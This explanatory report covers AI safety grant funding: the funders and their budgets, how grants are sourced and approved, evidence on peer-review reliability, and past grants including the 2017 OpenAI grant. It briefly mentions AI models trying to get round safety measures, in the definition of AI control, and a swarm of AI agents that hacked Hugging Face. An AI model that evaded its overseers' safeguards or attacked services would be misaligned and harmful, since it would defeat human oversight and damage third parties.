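# How to allocate grant funding for AI safety research

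## Who funds AI safety research, and how is a grant made?

AI safety research is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend or because people misuse it. The technical side includes alignment (getting a system to act as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities). Many funders also count research on AI policy as AI safety research. Staff at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do a good deal of this work, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, university groups, non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, and independent researchers.

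Companies pay for their own safety teams, and governments pay for their own institutes. Much of the other safety research depends on grants, which are money that a donor gives for a stated purpose and does not expect back. A grantmaker is a person who investigates possible grants and recommends or decides which to fund. Most grantmakers work for a foundation or fund whose money comes from a few very rich donors.

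### How much money there is

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. In 2025, a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Even counting only Coefficient's giving in 2025, funding grew by about 60% a year from 2017 to 2025.

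Coefficient gave the 2025 figure to 80,000 Hours privately. An outside check is useful because Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the guide's author. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders from a platform that itself hosts grants, reports that the 2025 entries in two of Coefficient's public grant lists add up to $409 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a total of $351 million for 2025, up from $168 million in 2024, but these totals cover only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and bringing them into the field).

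Under that same heading, Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Some of these commitments run for years, so part of the 2026 total will pay for later work. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, $68 million over three. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) also reports a billion dollars, but that figure is what Coefficient directed to all its causes in 2025, including global health and farm animals.

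The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026. Staff means full-time equivalents (FTEs) on AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 | Public grant lists; own plan; staff estimated |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 | 2026 estimated |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 | 2026 is an aim since removed from its site; staff estimated |
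| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 | 2026 is a ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100M | 12 | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | 10 | Published totals; 2026 main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 | Own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | 1 | 2025 estimated; 2026 from private communication |
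| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 | 2025 announced; 2026 estimated |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | 1 | Extrapolated from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | $10M | 2 | Estimated from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 | Own records; 2026 extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 | Public database; 2026 from the reserves of its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund |

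The 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion, including some double counting because several of these funders give through one another. The funders also work in different ways. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. SFF and Lightcone Commons use the S-process, in which panels of part-time evaluators state how much they value each applicant and software computes the grants. BlueDot makes many small, fast grants to newcomers to the field.

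The staff column also includes people who are not grantmakers. Manifund's figure of 75 for Coefficient combines the 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams with a share of its operations, communications and partnerships staff. Longview has 18 staff in the table but had six AI grantmakers going into 2026, according to its fundraising post *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

Government grants are small compared with the private total. The largest pooled fund in these sources is the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the fund at over £27 million and announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund combines public money with £5.6 million from OpenAI and contributions from Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web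 Services and several philanthropic funders. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and related problems.

Some support comes as computing power, which experiments on large models need in large amounts. Manifund records that in October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed $250 million worth of computing power over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That would be a very large gift compared with those in the table, but NVIDIA set the valuation itself, and computing power can't be used to pay salaries. The AI company Thinking Machines offers a smaller amount, up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service, to people doing safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*,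 2026). Much more cash may come from the founders and staff of AI companies, though many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

### From first contact to renewal

Suppose three researchers want $500,000 to spend a year studying whether AI models behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested. The researchers and a funder first have to find each other, which grantmakers call sourcing.

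In passive grantmaking, researchers send in a proposal and a grantmaker evaluates it. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker identifies a gap, then finds or recruits people and funds them to fill it. Hazell (2026) describes both in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, drawing on two and a half years at Coefficient. An active grantmaker might write the plan for a new organisation and pitch it to possible founders, or suggest a new line of work to an existing grantee. For example, Hazell suggested that one grantee, a research group called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, run a fellowship in practical policy skills. The group had already considered this, and his suggestion and the accompanying grant led it to go ahead.

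A request for proposals (RFP) combines the two, because the funder chooses a topic and then publicly invites applications. A typical example is Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The first form was meant to take under an hour, and applicants could expect a final decision within eight weeks. Other calls begin with an expression of interest (EOI), a short application that the funder uses to decide whom to invite to write a full one. Coefficient's biosecurity team asked for an EOI of at most 500 words in a call that appeared in the blog post *Open Thread 428* in spring 2026.

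Six of the thirteen funders in the table take general applications, and they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the column's total. Coefficient has open requests for proposals (RFPs), and one of its teams accepts general applications, but according to Manifund, Coefficient's grants usually come out of its own research. Macroscopic does not answer most of the proposals it receives, and Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. A researcher whom no grantmaker has heard of therefore can't get most of the money unless a suitable RFP is open.

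Once a proposal is submitted, the funder screens it. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for the information that would let him say no fastest, so he can spend his time on stronger proposals and avoid giving applicants false hope. Coefficient automatically filters out submissions to Project Tailwind, its call for founders of new AI safety organisations, if they are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or look AI-generated.

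The grantmaker investigates each proposal that passes the initial screening. It asks whether the project would matter if it went well, whether others have tried something similar, and whether the applicants can carry it out. Because applicants have an incentive to overstate their prospects, the grantmaker also takes references from people who have worked closely with them and from neutral experts who can judge their work. A referee may describe past problems, and no rule determines how much these should count against an applicant. For example, a referee might report that an applicant's last project collapsed because he shouted at his staff, but that he has since got help and gets on well with his present team.

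All this feeds a judgement about whether the project clears the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. In global health Coefficient states its bar as a number. The unit is the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and each dollar of a grant must do a large multiple of that good. 80,000 Hours gives the multiple as at least 2,000 and adds that it varies from year to year. Zvi (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, reproduces a passage by Coefficient's Dylan Matthews that gives it as 1,000. With the lower figure, a project that costs *C* and has a probability *p* of producing benefits worth *V* clears the bar when

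*p* × *V* ≥ 1,000 × *C*.

Matthews applies this to the Jones Act, an American shipping law that many economists want repealed. Coefficient would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of bringing repeal forward by ten years, so it values those ten years at about $170 billion in its own unit.

Coefficient does not use the multiple for AI safety, where there is no agreed *V* to put into the formula. Its AI safety grantmakers do rough calculations for parts of a problem, such as how many people will attend a conference. For the overall decision, they rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and how similar grants turned out. They judge whether a proposal meets the bar mostly by comparing it with others they have seen, so two careful grantmakers can set the bar at different levels.

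If the grantmaker is in favour, she writes a recommendation and someone else approves it. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. In its fastest recent example, Coefficient Giving approved a grant 12 days after the first conversation. This was a first grant of $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that draws mathematicians into AI safety. At a donor adviser, the donor may make the final decision. Donors usually know the field less well than the grantmaker and care more about whether the project excites them personally.

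Grant conditions also come out of these discussions. Hazell stresses that the choice is rarely a simple yes or no. The grantmaker may ask our three researchers for a budget that drops one strand of work and doubles another, tie the second half of the money to a milestone, or urge them to hire someone they hadn't considered. Some grants have no restrictions.

Payment can lag well behind approval. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to an *Inside Philanthropy* report cited by Manifund. A funder may also withdraw a recommendation, as SFF did in October 2026, three days after publishing it, because of public statements by the recipient.

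After that, the grantmaker and grantee keep in touch, anywhere from once a year to every other week, until the money runs low and they discuss renewal. A renewal can be much larger than earlier grants. Epoch AI's $68 million, for example, is more than double the support it had from Coefficient over the previous four years. Other grants are not renewed, and grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that some grantees were shocked to lose their funding because they had evidently not understood earlier warnings.

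### What is scarce

Every stage up to approval takes time from someone who can judge the work, and few people can. Coefficient Giving says a lack of staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. In March 2026, Hazell estimated, with low confidence, that the whole field had 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers.

AI companies release new models every few months, so a proposal to study one generation can be out of date before the funder responds. Funders differ greatly in how fast they decide. BlueDot's application for its smallest grants takes about 15 minutes to fill in, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026 and promised decisions that summer, but Manifund found that it had announced no recipients by 1 November. Its grants are larger and the science may well need closer review, but by November an experiment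 designed around that spring's models is less useful.

Coefficient reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it now encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for staff. The number of researchers is hard to estimate. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) put it at about 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. The fullest later count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), is roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. Its author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each work on AI safety.

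Some readers thought the count was too low, and others thought it was too high. An academic in technical safety pointed out that it covers only people employed at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it leaves out university researchers who do the same work under another name and probably many people at Chinese institutes. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the author listed as having 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of them belonged in the count. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

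The biggest uncertainty is how many safety staff the companies employ. The same list has 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the data firm Glass.ai found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. Glass.ai used a wide definition that included security work, temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. The three larger companies still called its estimate too low, but declined to supply a better one.

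The count of 1,100 looks too low, though nobody can say by how much. The growth rate is perhaps more useful than the total. The author's fitted curve shows technical headcount growing by 21% a year, about a third of the rate at which donors' money has grown since 2017. Even if the count misses half the field, that gap remains unless the missing half has grown far faster than the rest.

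## How well do expert reviewers judge research proposals?

Since few people can judge AI safety proposals, a funder has to decide how many reviewers should read each proposal and how far to trust their verdicts. Researchers who study expert review in other fields distinguish reliability, the degree to which reviewers of the same proposal agree, from validity, the degree to which their scores predict how the research turns out. Reviews can be reliable without being valid. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) imagine committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain, and so agree with each other but choose badly.

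Most of the evidence below comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, and from machine-learning conferences, where AI safety researchers also publish.

### Do reviewers agree?

At NIH, about three scientists critique and score each application before a panel discusses it. NIH does not give researchers access to the records of real reviews, so a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran simulated ones. Their paper, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), compared 43 reviewers' scores and critiques of 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. The result of a review depended more on who the reviewer was than on what the applicant proposed. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), the team's explanation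 is that each reviewer converted weaknesses into a score consistently, but different reviewers did so differently, so the same number of weaknesses could lead to quite different scores.

Discussion can bring the reviewers on a panel into agreement without bringing different panels any closer together. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports on four mock panels, measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. A funder whose staff reach consensus in a meeting therefore can't assume that a different group would have made the same decision.

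These results cover a narrow range of proposals. NIH eventually funded every application in the experiment, some only after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. UW–Madison therefore concludes that reviewers cannot tell proposals apart once the weaker ones are removed. Reviewers are much better at spotting weak proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was worth funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

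In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested their reviewers by having two independent committees review the same random tenth of all submissions, including weak ones. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two experiments.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
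| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

So a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is based on few accepted papers, and Cortes and Lawrence think the true overlap could have been from just under 40% to just over 60%. The larger experiment had almost the same result, even though annual submissions had grown more than fivefold by then. It may overstate the disagreement a little, because some authors responded only to the more favourable set of reviews.

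The 2021 committees agreed much less about which papers deserved a talk or a "spotlight". Each recommended about 3% of papers. One committee picked 29 and the other 25, with three in common, whereas random picks would have had about one in common. Choosing talks involves guessing what will interest a broad audience, so it is more subjective than scoring papers. But a funder who can support only a few per cent of applicants must be about as selective, and Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis suggests that a stricter threshold would generally make acceptance more arbitrary.

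Some of the disagreement does no harm. When the organisers asked the people who had led the committees about the split decisions, they said in 48% of their answers that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. If two projects are equally good, a funder loses nothing by picking one over the other. In other cases, one committee had caught an incorrect proof or close prior work that the other missed, and a second careful reader is most useful there.

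### How many reviewers does a decision need?

Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels out some of their individual quirks. Let *r* be the reliability of one reviewer's score, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. If the total variation is 1, the remaining 1 − *r* comes from the reviewers and from chance. The average of *k* independent scores keeps all of *r* but shrinks the rest to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average is therefore *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

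*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.2, three reviewers give *R* = 0.6/1.4 = 0.43, and ten give 2/2.8 = 0.71. It takes sixteen to reach 3.2/4 = 0.8. Each additional reviewer adds less to *R*, from 0.13 for the second to 0.02 for the tenth.

Measured values of *r* fall on both sides of 0.2. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) estimates that three reviewers together reach a reliability of 0.2 and that it would take twelve to reach 0.5. By the formula, a single review has a reliability of only 0.077. The estimates come from 412 scientists who each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, or about 26 reviews per application. As in the Wisconsin panels, NIH had eventually funded all the applications, though the scientists reviewed half of them in their original, unsuccessful versions.

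In *Why do reviewers disagree*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024, including reviews of rejected applications. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before analysing the data. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The table applies the formula to both ends of that range and to the NIH estimate.

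| Source of the estimate | One reviewer | Three | Ten | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, from Forscher and colleagues | 0.077 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 48 |
| Foundation Dam, from Hesselberg and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 19 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society, from Hesselberg and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 10 |

Reliability can be low even when reviewers give similar scores. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the lowest reliability but also the smallest disagreement, an average of 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. Its scores were bunched together, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications. This effect, called range restriction, may also explain an apparent exception to the general pattern. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts who assess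 these European Union grants, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers can give similar scores to each one and still disagree about which is best.

Training reviewers or correcting for harsh ones probably wouldn't reduce disagreement much. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted for each reviewer's general tendency to score high or low, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how individual reviewers read individual applications. Reviewers assigned to assess an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members, a small gain for the extra hours.

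In AI safety, assigning sixteen readers to each proposal would occupy between a quarter and a half of the 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers in Hazell's estimate. That is far too many for a $50,000 grant and would be hard to arrange even for a $10 million one. It makes more sense to have one or two readers reject the clear failures, which reviewers tend to agree on, and to save extra readers for expensive proposals near the funding bar. If reviewers still can't separate the proposals after a few more readings, Forscher and colleagues suggest choosing among the sound ones by lottery.

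The formula also assumes that reviewers err independently. Two grantmakers who trained together, read the same forum posts and call the same referee will share some mistakes, so adding the second improves the decision by less than the formula predicts. Discussion before scoring makes their mistakes more alike, and it may also lower applicants' scores. In the experiments in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts*, 369 evaluators from seven universities judged 97 projects, and some of them saw other people's scores. Evaluators were more likely to lower their own score after seeing critical ones than to raise it after seeing better ones. A funder can limit both effects of discussion by having reviewers write down their scores before they talk.

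A funder can also use those separate scores to estimate how reliable its own reviews are, and it may not need to run the whole process twice, as NeurIPS did. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates how noisy review is at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, by simulating two committees. With three reviewers per paper, the simulation matches the level of disagreement that NeurIPS measured in 2021.

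### Do scores predict results?

A funder could tolerate some disagreement among reviewers if their average score still predicted which projects would succeed. The largest test uses 137,215 NIH project grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH turns each panel's scores into percentiles, where 0 is best and 100 is worst, and mostly funds applications in that order. The original analysis compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, past grants, experience and institutions. A score about ten percentile points worse went with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%, so the panels had evidently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

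Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better. They found that scores within that group did little to distinguish productive grants from unproductive ones. *Research Funding*, which argues for awarding grants partly by lottery, describes the scores' predictive ability as scarcely better than chance. It also cites two earlier studies with similar results, one of more than 400 NIH grants and one of 1,492.

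The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. In the full sample, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop is about 43 citations, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. An effect of this size is clear across 137,215 grants and useful to a funder who makes thousands of them, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two applications at the 8th and 15th percentiles.

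Range restriction matters here too. Suppose that scores and results have a correlation of ρ among all applications, and let *u* be the standard deviation of scores among funded applications divided by the standard deviation among all of them. If both quantities are normally distributed, the correlation among funded applications is

ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²).

For a funder that takes the top fifth of applications, *u* is about 0.47, and a correlation of 0.30 in the full pool shrinks to about 0.15 among the winners. It shrinks because the data leave out the weak applications, on which the reviewers' judgement would have looked best, not because the reviewers are worse at their job. Fang and colleagues' result is therefore poor evidence that panels can't recognise bad science, but better evidence about how well they choose between good applications and slightly better ones, as they must when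 money is short.

Neither analysis can show what the rejected applicants would have achieved with the money. Following up on them wouldn't show this either, because a grant itself helps people publish. A funder that looks only at its own grantees has the same problem.

The NIH data contain one hint that discretion can be valuable. About 1% of the grants went to applications that scored worse than the 50th percentile but that NIH staff chose to fund anyway. Among these grants, worse scores went with more citations, so the staff may have seen something that the panel had missed. This is encouraging for AI safety grantmakers, who make individual judgements like this all the time. But NIH staff rarely overruled panels, presumably when they felt sure, and a grantmaker who decides every case alone may not do as well.

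Conference papers avoid part of this problem, because authors usually publish a rejected paper somewhere else. In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence followed up the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers could identify poor papers but were bad at identifying good ones. Some of the gap is due to the narrower range of scores among accepted papers, which were the top quarter of submissions. Still, the most-cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

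Reviewers have particular trouble judging originality and importance. NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 could flag a paper as different enough from the usual submissions to have a major impact. The two committees' flags had a correlation of 0.27, about half that of their quality scores, and predicted citations only weakly. Forscher and colleagues estimate that NIH would need 17 to 21 reviewers to judge a proposal's significance with a reliability of even 0.5. NIH reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because it is easy to count someone's papers and grants. A funder could therefore increase agreement among its reviewers by rewarding track records, but this would disadvantage newcomers and unusual ideas.

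In the NIH data, scores were most informative among the best-rated applications and for the most-cited papers, which is some evidence against the claim that panels avoid bold work. But a paper can be highly cited without being especially novel, and the boldest proposals may be among those that NIH never funded.

### Where the biomedical evidence may not carry over

NIH project grants mostly go to working scientists with a laboratory and a publication record, and several of the studies above used only proposals that had already succeeded. An open call in AI safety attracts strong researchers, but also students and people whose proposals are off-topic. Two grantmakers who read all of these proposals will probably agree more often than you would expect from the NIH figures, though they may not agree any more often about the last five candidates.

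AI safety grantmakers can also get more information than NIH reviewers. An NIH reviewer judges a written application of about a dozen pages and is told to disregard the budget. An AI safety grantmaker can interview the applicants, call their former colleagues, and change the plan before approving it. This ought to improve the decision, especially about whether a team can do what it promises, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

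The biggest limitation of this evidence is that every validity study here measures success by publications, citations or patents. Citations are a rough guide to scientific influence and a worse guide to whether research has made AI less dangerous. A test for dangerous abilities may earn few citations even if three companies adopt it, while a widely cited paper on training methods may mostly help developers build more capable systems. Even if reviewers could predict citations perfectly, an AI safety funder would still not know whether they could predict which research will make AI safer.

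NeurIPS is closer to AI safety in subject, but its reviewers judge finished papers, so they can check the proofs or experimental results. Proposal reviewers have to guess what the results will be, so agreement on AI safety proposals could well be lower than it was at NeurIPS. It may be lower still for policy research. Hesselberg and colleagues found the most disagreement in the humanities and the least in mathematics and natural science, although the difference was only about 13% of the average disagreement and came almost entirely from one funder.

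### Reviewers who are close to the applicant

In a small field, the people who best understand a proposal often work on the same problem as the applicant. Excluding them as reviewers reduces the risk of favouritism but loses their knowledge. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measured both effects at NIH.

Li treated reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work. Reviewers also tend to cite good scientists, so simply comparing applicants with more and fewer citations from the panel would not separate bias from quality. She therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more sway over a panel than temporary ones. The appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that these applicants were of similar quality, so any advantage from being cited by more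 permanent members points to bias.

"Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation" (Li, 2017) found that NIH reviewers favoured projects in their own area but were also better at telling which of those projects were good. Their expertise improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Requiring impartial reviewers could therefore lower the quality of the research a funder supports.

The balance of costs and benefits could reverse over time. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li says that researchers who expect reviewers to be biased against them may put less effort into their applications or their research. In a research highlight from the American Economic Association, she adds that people may avoid entering a field that looks like a club. Her estimate of costs and benefits covers only the choice among people who applied. The people who never apply could matter a good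 deal to AI safety funders, who are trying to bring in researchers from other fields and countries.

Specialists also disagree with each other. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their expertise in a topic disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, though the researchers had expected the specialists to agree more. Specialists may notice flaws that informed people disagree about, or funders may send them the hardest cases. Either way, a funder that relies on a single specialist may hear only one side of a dispute.

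Li's results are about reviewers who know and cite an applicant's work. They support conflict-of-interest rules that let these reviewers score proposals as long as they declare the connection. If *r* is 0.2, excluding one of three reviewers without a replacement cuts reliability from 0.43 to 0.33, and the excluded reviewer may be the best informed. Her results give no support for letting people vote on grants to their employer, business partner, housemate or spouse. These people may still have useful information, which a grantmaker can collect as a reference and weigh with the relationship in mind.

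Li found that reviewers were biased towards their own area, so the bias does the most damage when proposals from different areas compete for the same money. An interpretability researcher is well placed to rank interpretability proposals, but less so to judge whether the best of them deserves money more than a proposal on AI policy. A funder would do better to give that decision to someone with no stake in either area.

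## What do past AI safety grants show about funders' judgement?

AI safety funders have been making grants for over a decade, long enough for some early ones to have had visible results. Their record is more direct evidence than studies of peer review, which mostly measure success by citations and so can't show whether grants make AI safer.

### The successes that funders cite

The best-known success is MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes that Coefficient first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It had no permanent full-time staff, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people per cohort, and its alumni work at the largest AI companies and in government.

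Coefficient's published grant entries suggest a later start than Berger gives. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, recorded three grants to MATS totalling $195,000, for what was then a two-month programme. When it gave $1,008,127 for the second cohort, it dated its previous support to November 2021. Berger may be counting an earlier grant to the same students. Either way, the first grant was small and the programme grew much larger.

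The growth is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because it partly reflects further money from the same funder. Open Philanthropy gave another $2,047,268 for the third cohort, which brings these entries to $3.25 million, nearly 17 times the first $195,000. It matters more whether MATS fellows do useful research that they would not otherwise have done. Kidd, who works at MATS, describes the alternative as junior researchers applying for their own funding, moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor answers their emails. Some fellows would presumably have entered the field that way, so not everything MATS alumni do is due to the programme.

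Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists about ten other successes. Coefficient supported Percy Liang at Stanford to create Cybench, which developers and government institutes use to test new models' hacking ability before release. Epoch AI's data appear in UK government work and in the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of safety measures that should work even if a model is trying to get round them, and the UK's AI Security Institute now works on it too. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood was one of two key organisations OpenAI brought in after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

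These cases are more persuasive than headcount because people outside the funder chose to use the work. But Coefficient published its list to attract donors who could give at least $250,000 a year, so it had an incentive to pick its best examples. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish. That is plausible, especially for policy grants, but outsiders can't assess them, and some failures may be just as sensitive.

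A success story also needs some evidence of what would have happened without the grant. 80,000 Hours gives an example from Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient. Two researchers were leaving a major AI company, and Coefficient's seed money allowed them to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and Brewer thinks a slower decision would probably have lost the researchers. This is only her estimate, but the job offers make it more credible that the grant mattered. If another funder had been ready to pay, the organisation's success would show nothing about Coefficient's judgement.

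Funders also make mistakes by not funding work they should have, and a list of grants won't show those mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had funded some of this work in the meantime. Coefficient then increased its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

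### The grant to OpenAI

The most disputed grant in the field is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI, a non-profit founded in 2015, had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and a partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, and he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

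Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It thought that a few leading AI research organisations, of which OpenAI and DeepMind seemed the best examples, would largely determine whether safety research became respectable and whether good researchers could do it. It also thought that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on safety. Because it doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, it preferred a relationship that would be useful in many possible futures to a bet on one line of research.

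Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important, but that importance also made any harm from the grant more serious. Critics argue that the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI development, which leaves less time for safety research. The implied endorsement may have mattered more than the money, since it may have encouraged talented, safety-minded people to work at OpenAI. Defenders reply that $30 million was a low price for a board seat at such a company, and that Open Philanthropy's influence probably led OpenAI to do more alignment research.

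When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, because he thought the company that would probably have existed in its place would have cared less about the risks. He said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. Criticism of the grant continued. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), posted in May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient called for more people to apply for grantmaking jobs. A reader replied that the OpenAI grant looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and that Coefficient should reflect publicly on what went wrong.

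The disagreement about the grant is hard to resolve because it depends on how much the grant sped up OpenAI, how much it changed OpenAI's safety work, and how to weigh those effects against each other. People who agree about everything OpenAI has done since 2017 could still disagree about the grant.

Open Philanthropy planned to review its grant to OpenAI informally each year and more deeply after three years. It wrote down sensible questions for these reviews, such as whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, but it did not say what answers it expected or what would count as failure. None of the questions was directly about whether the grant had sped up AI development.

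The grant also shows how close an adviser can be to an applicant. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading organisations. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this at the time. Its view of OpenAI's importance turned out to be correct, but readers had good reason to want a second opinion from someone without these ties.

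### An outside review of one fund

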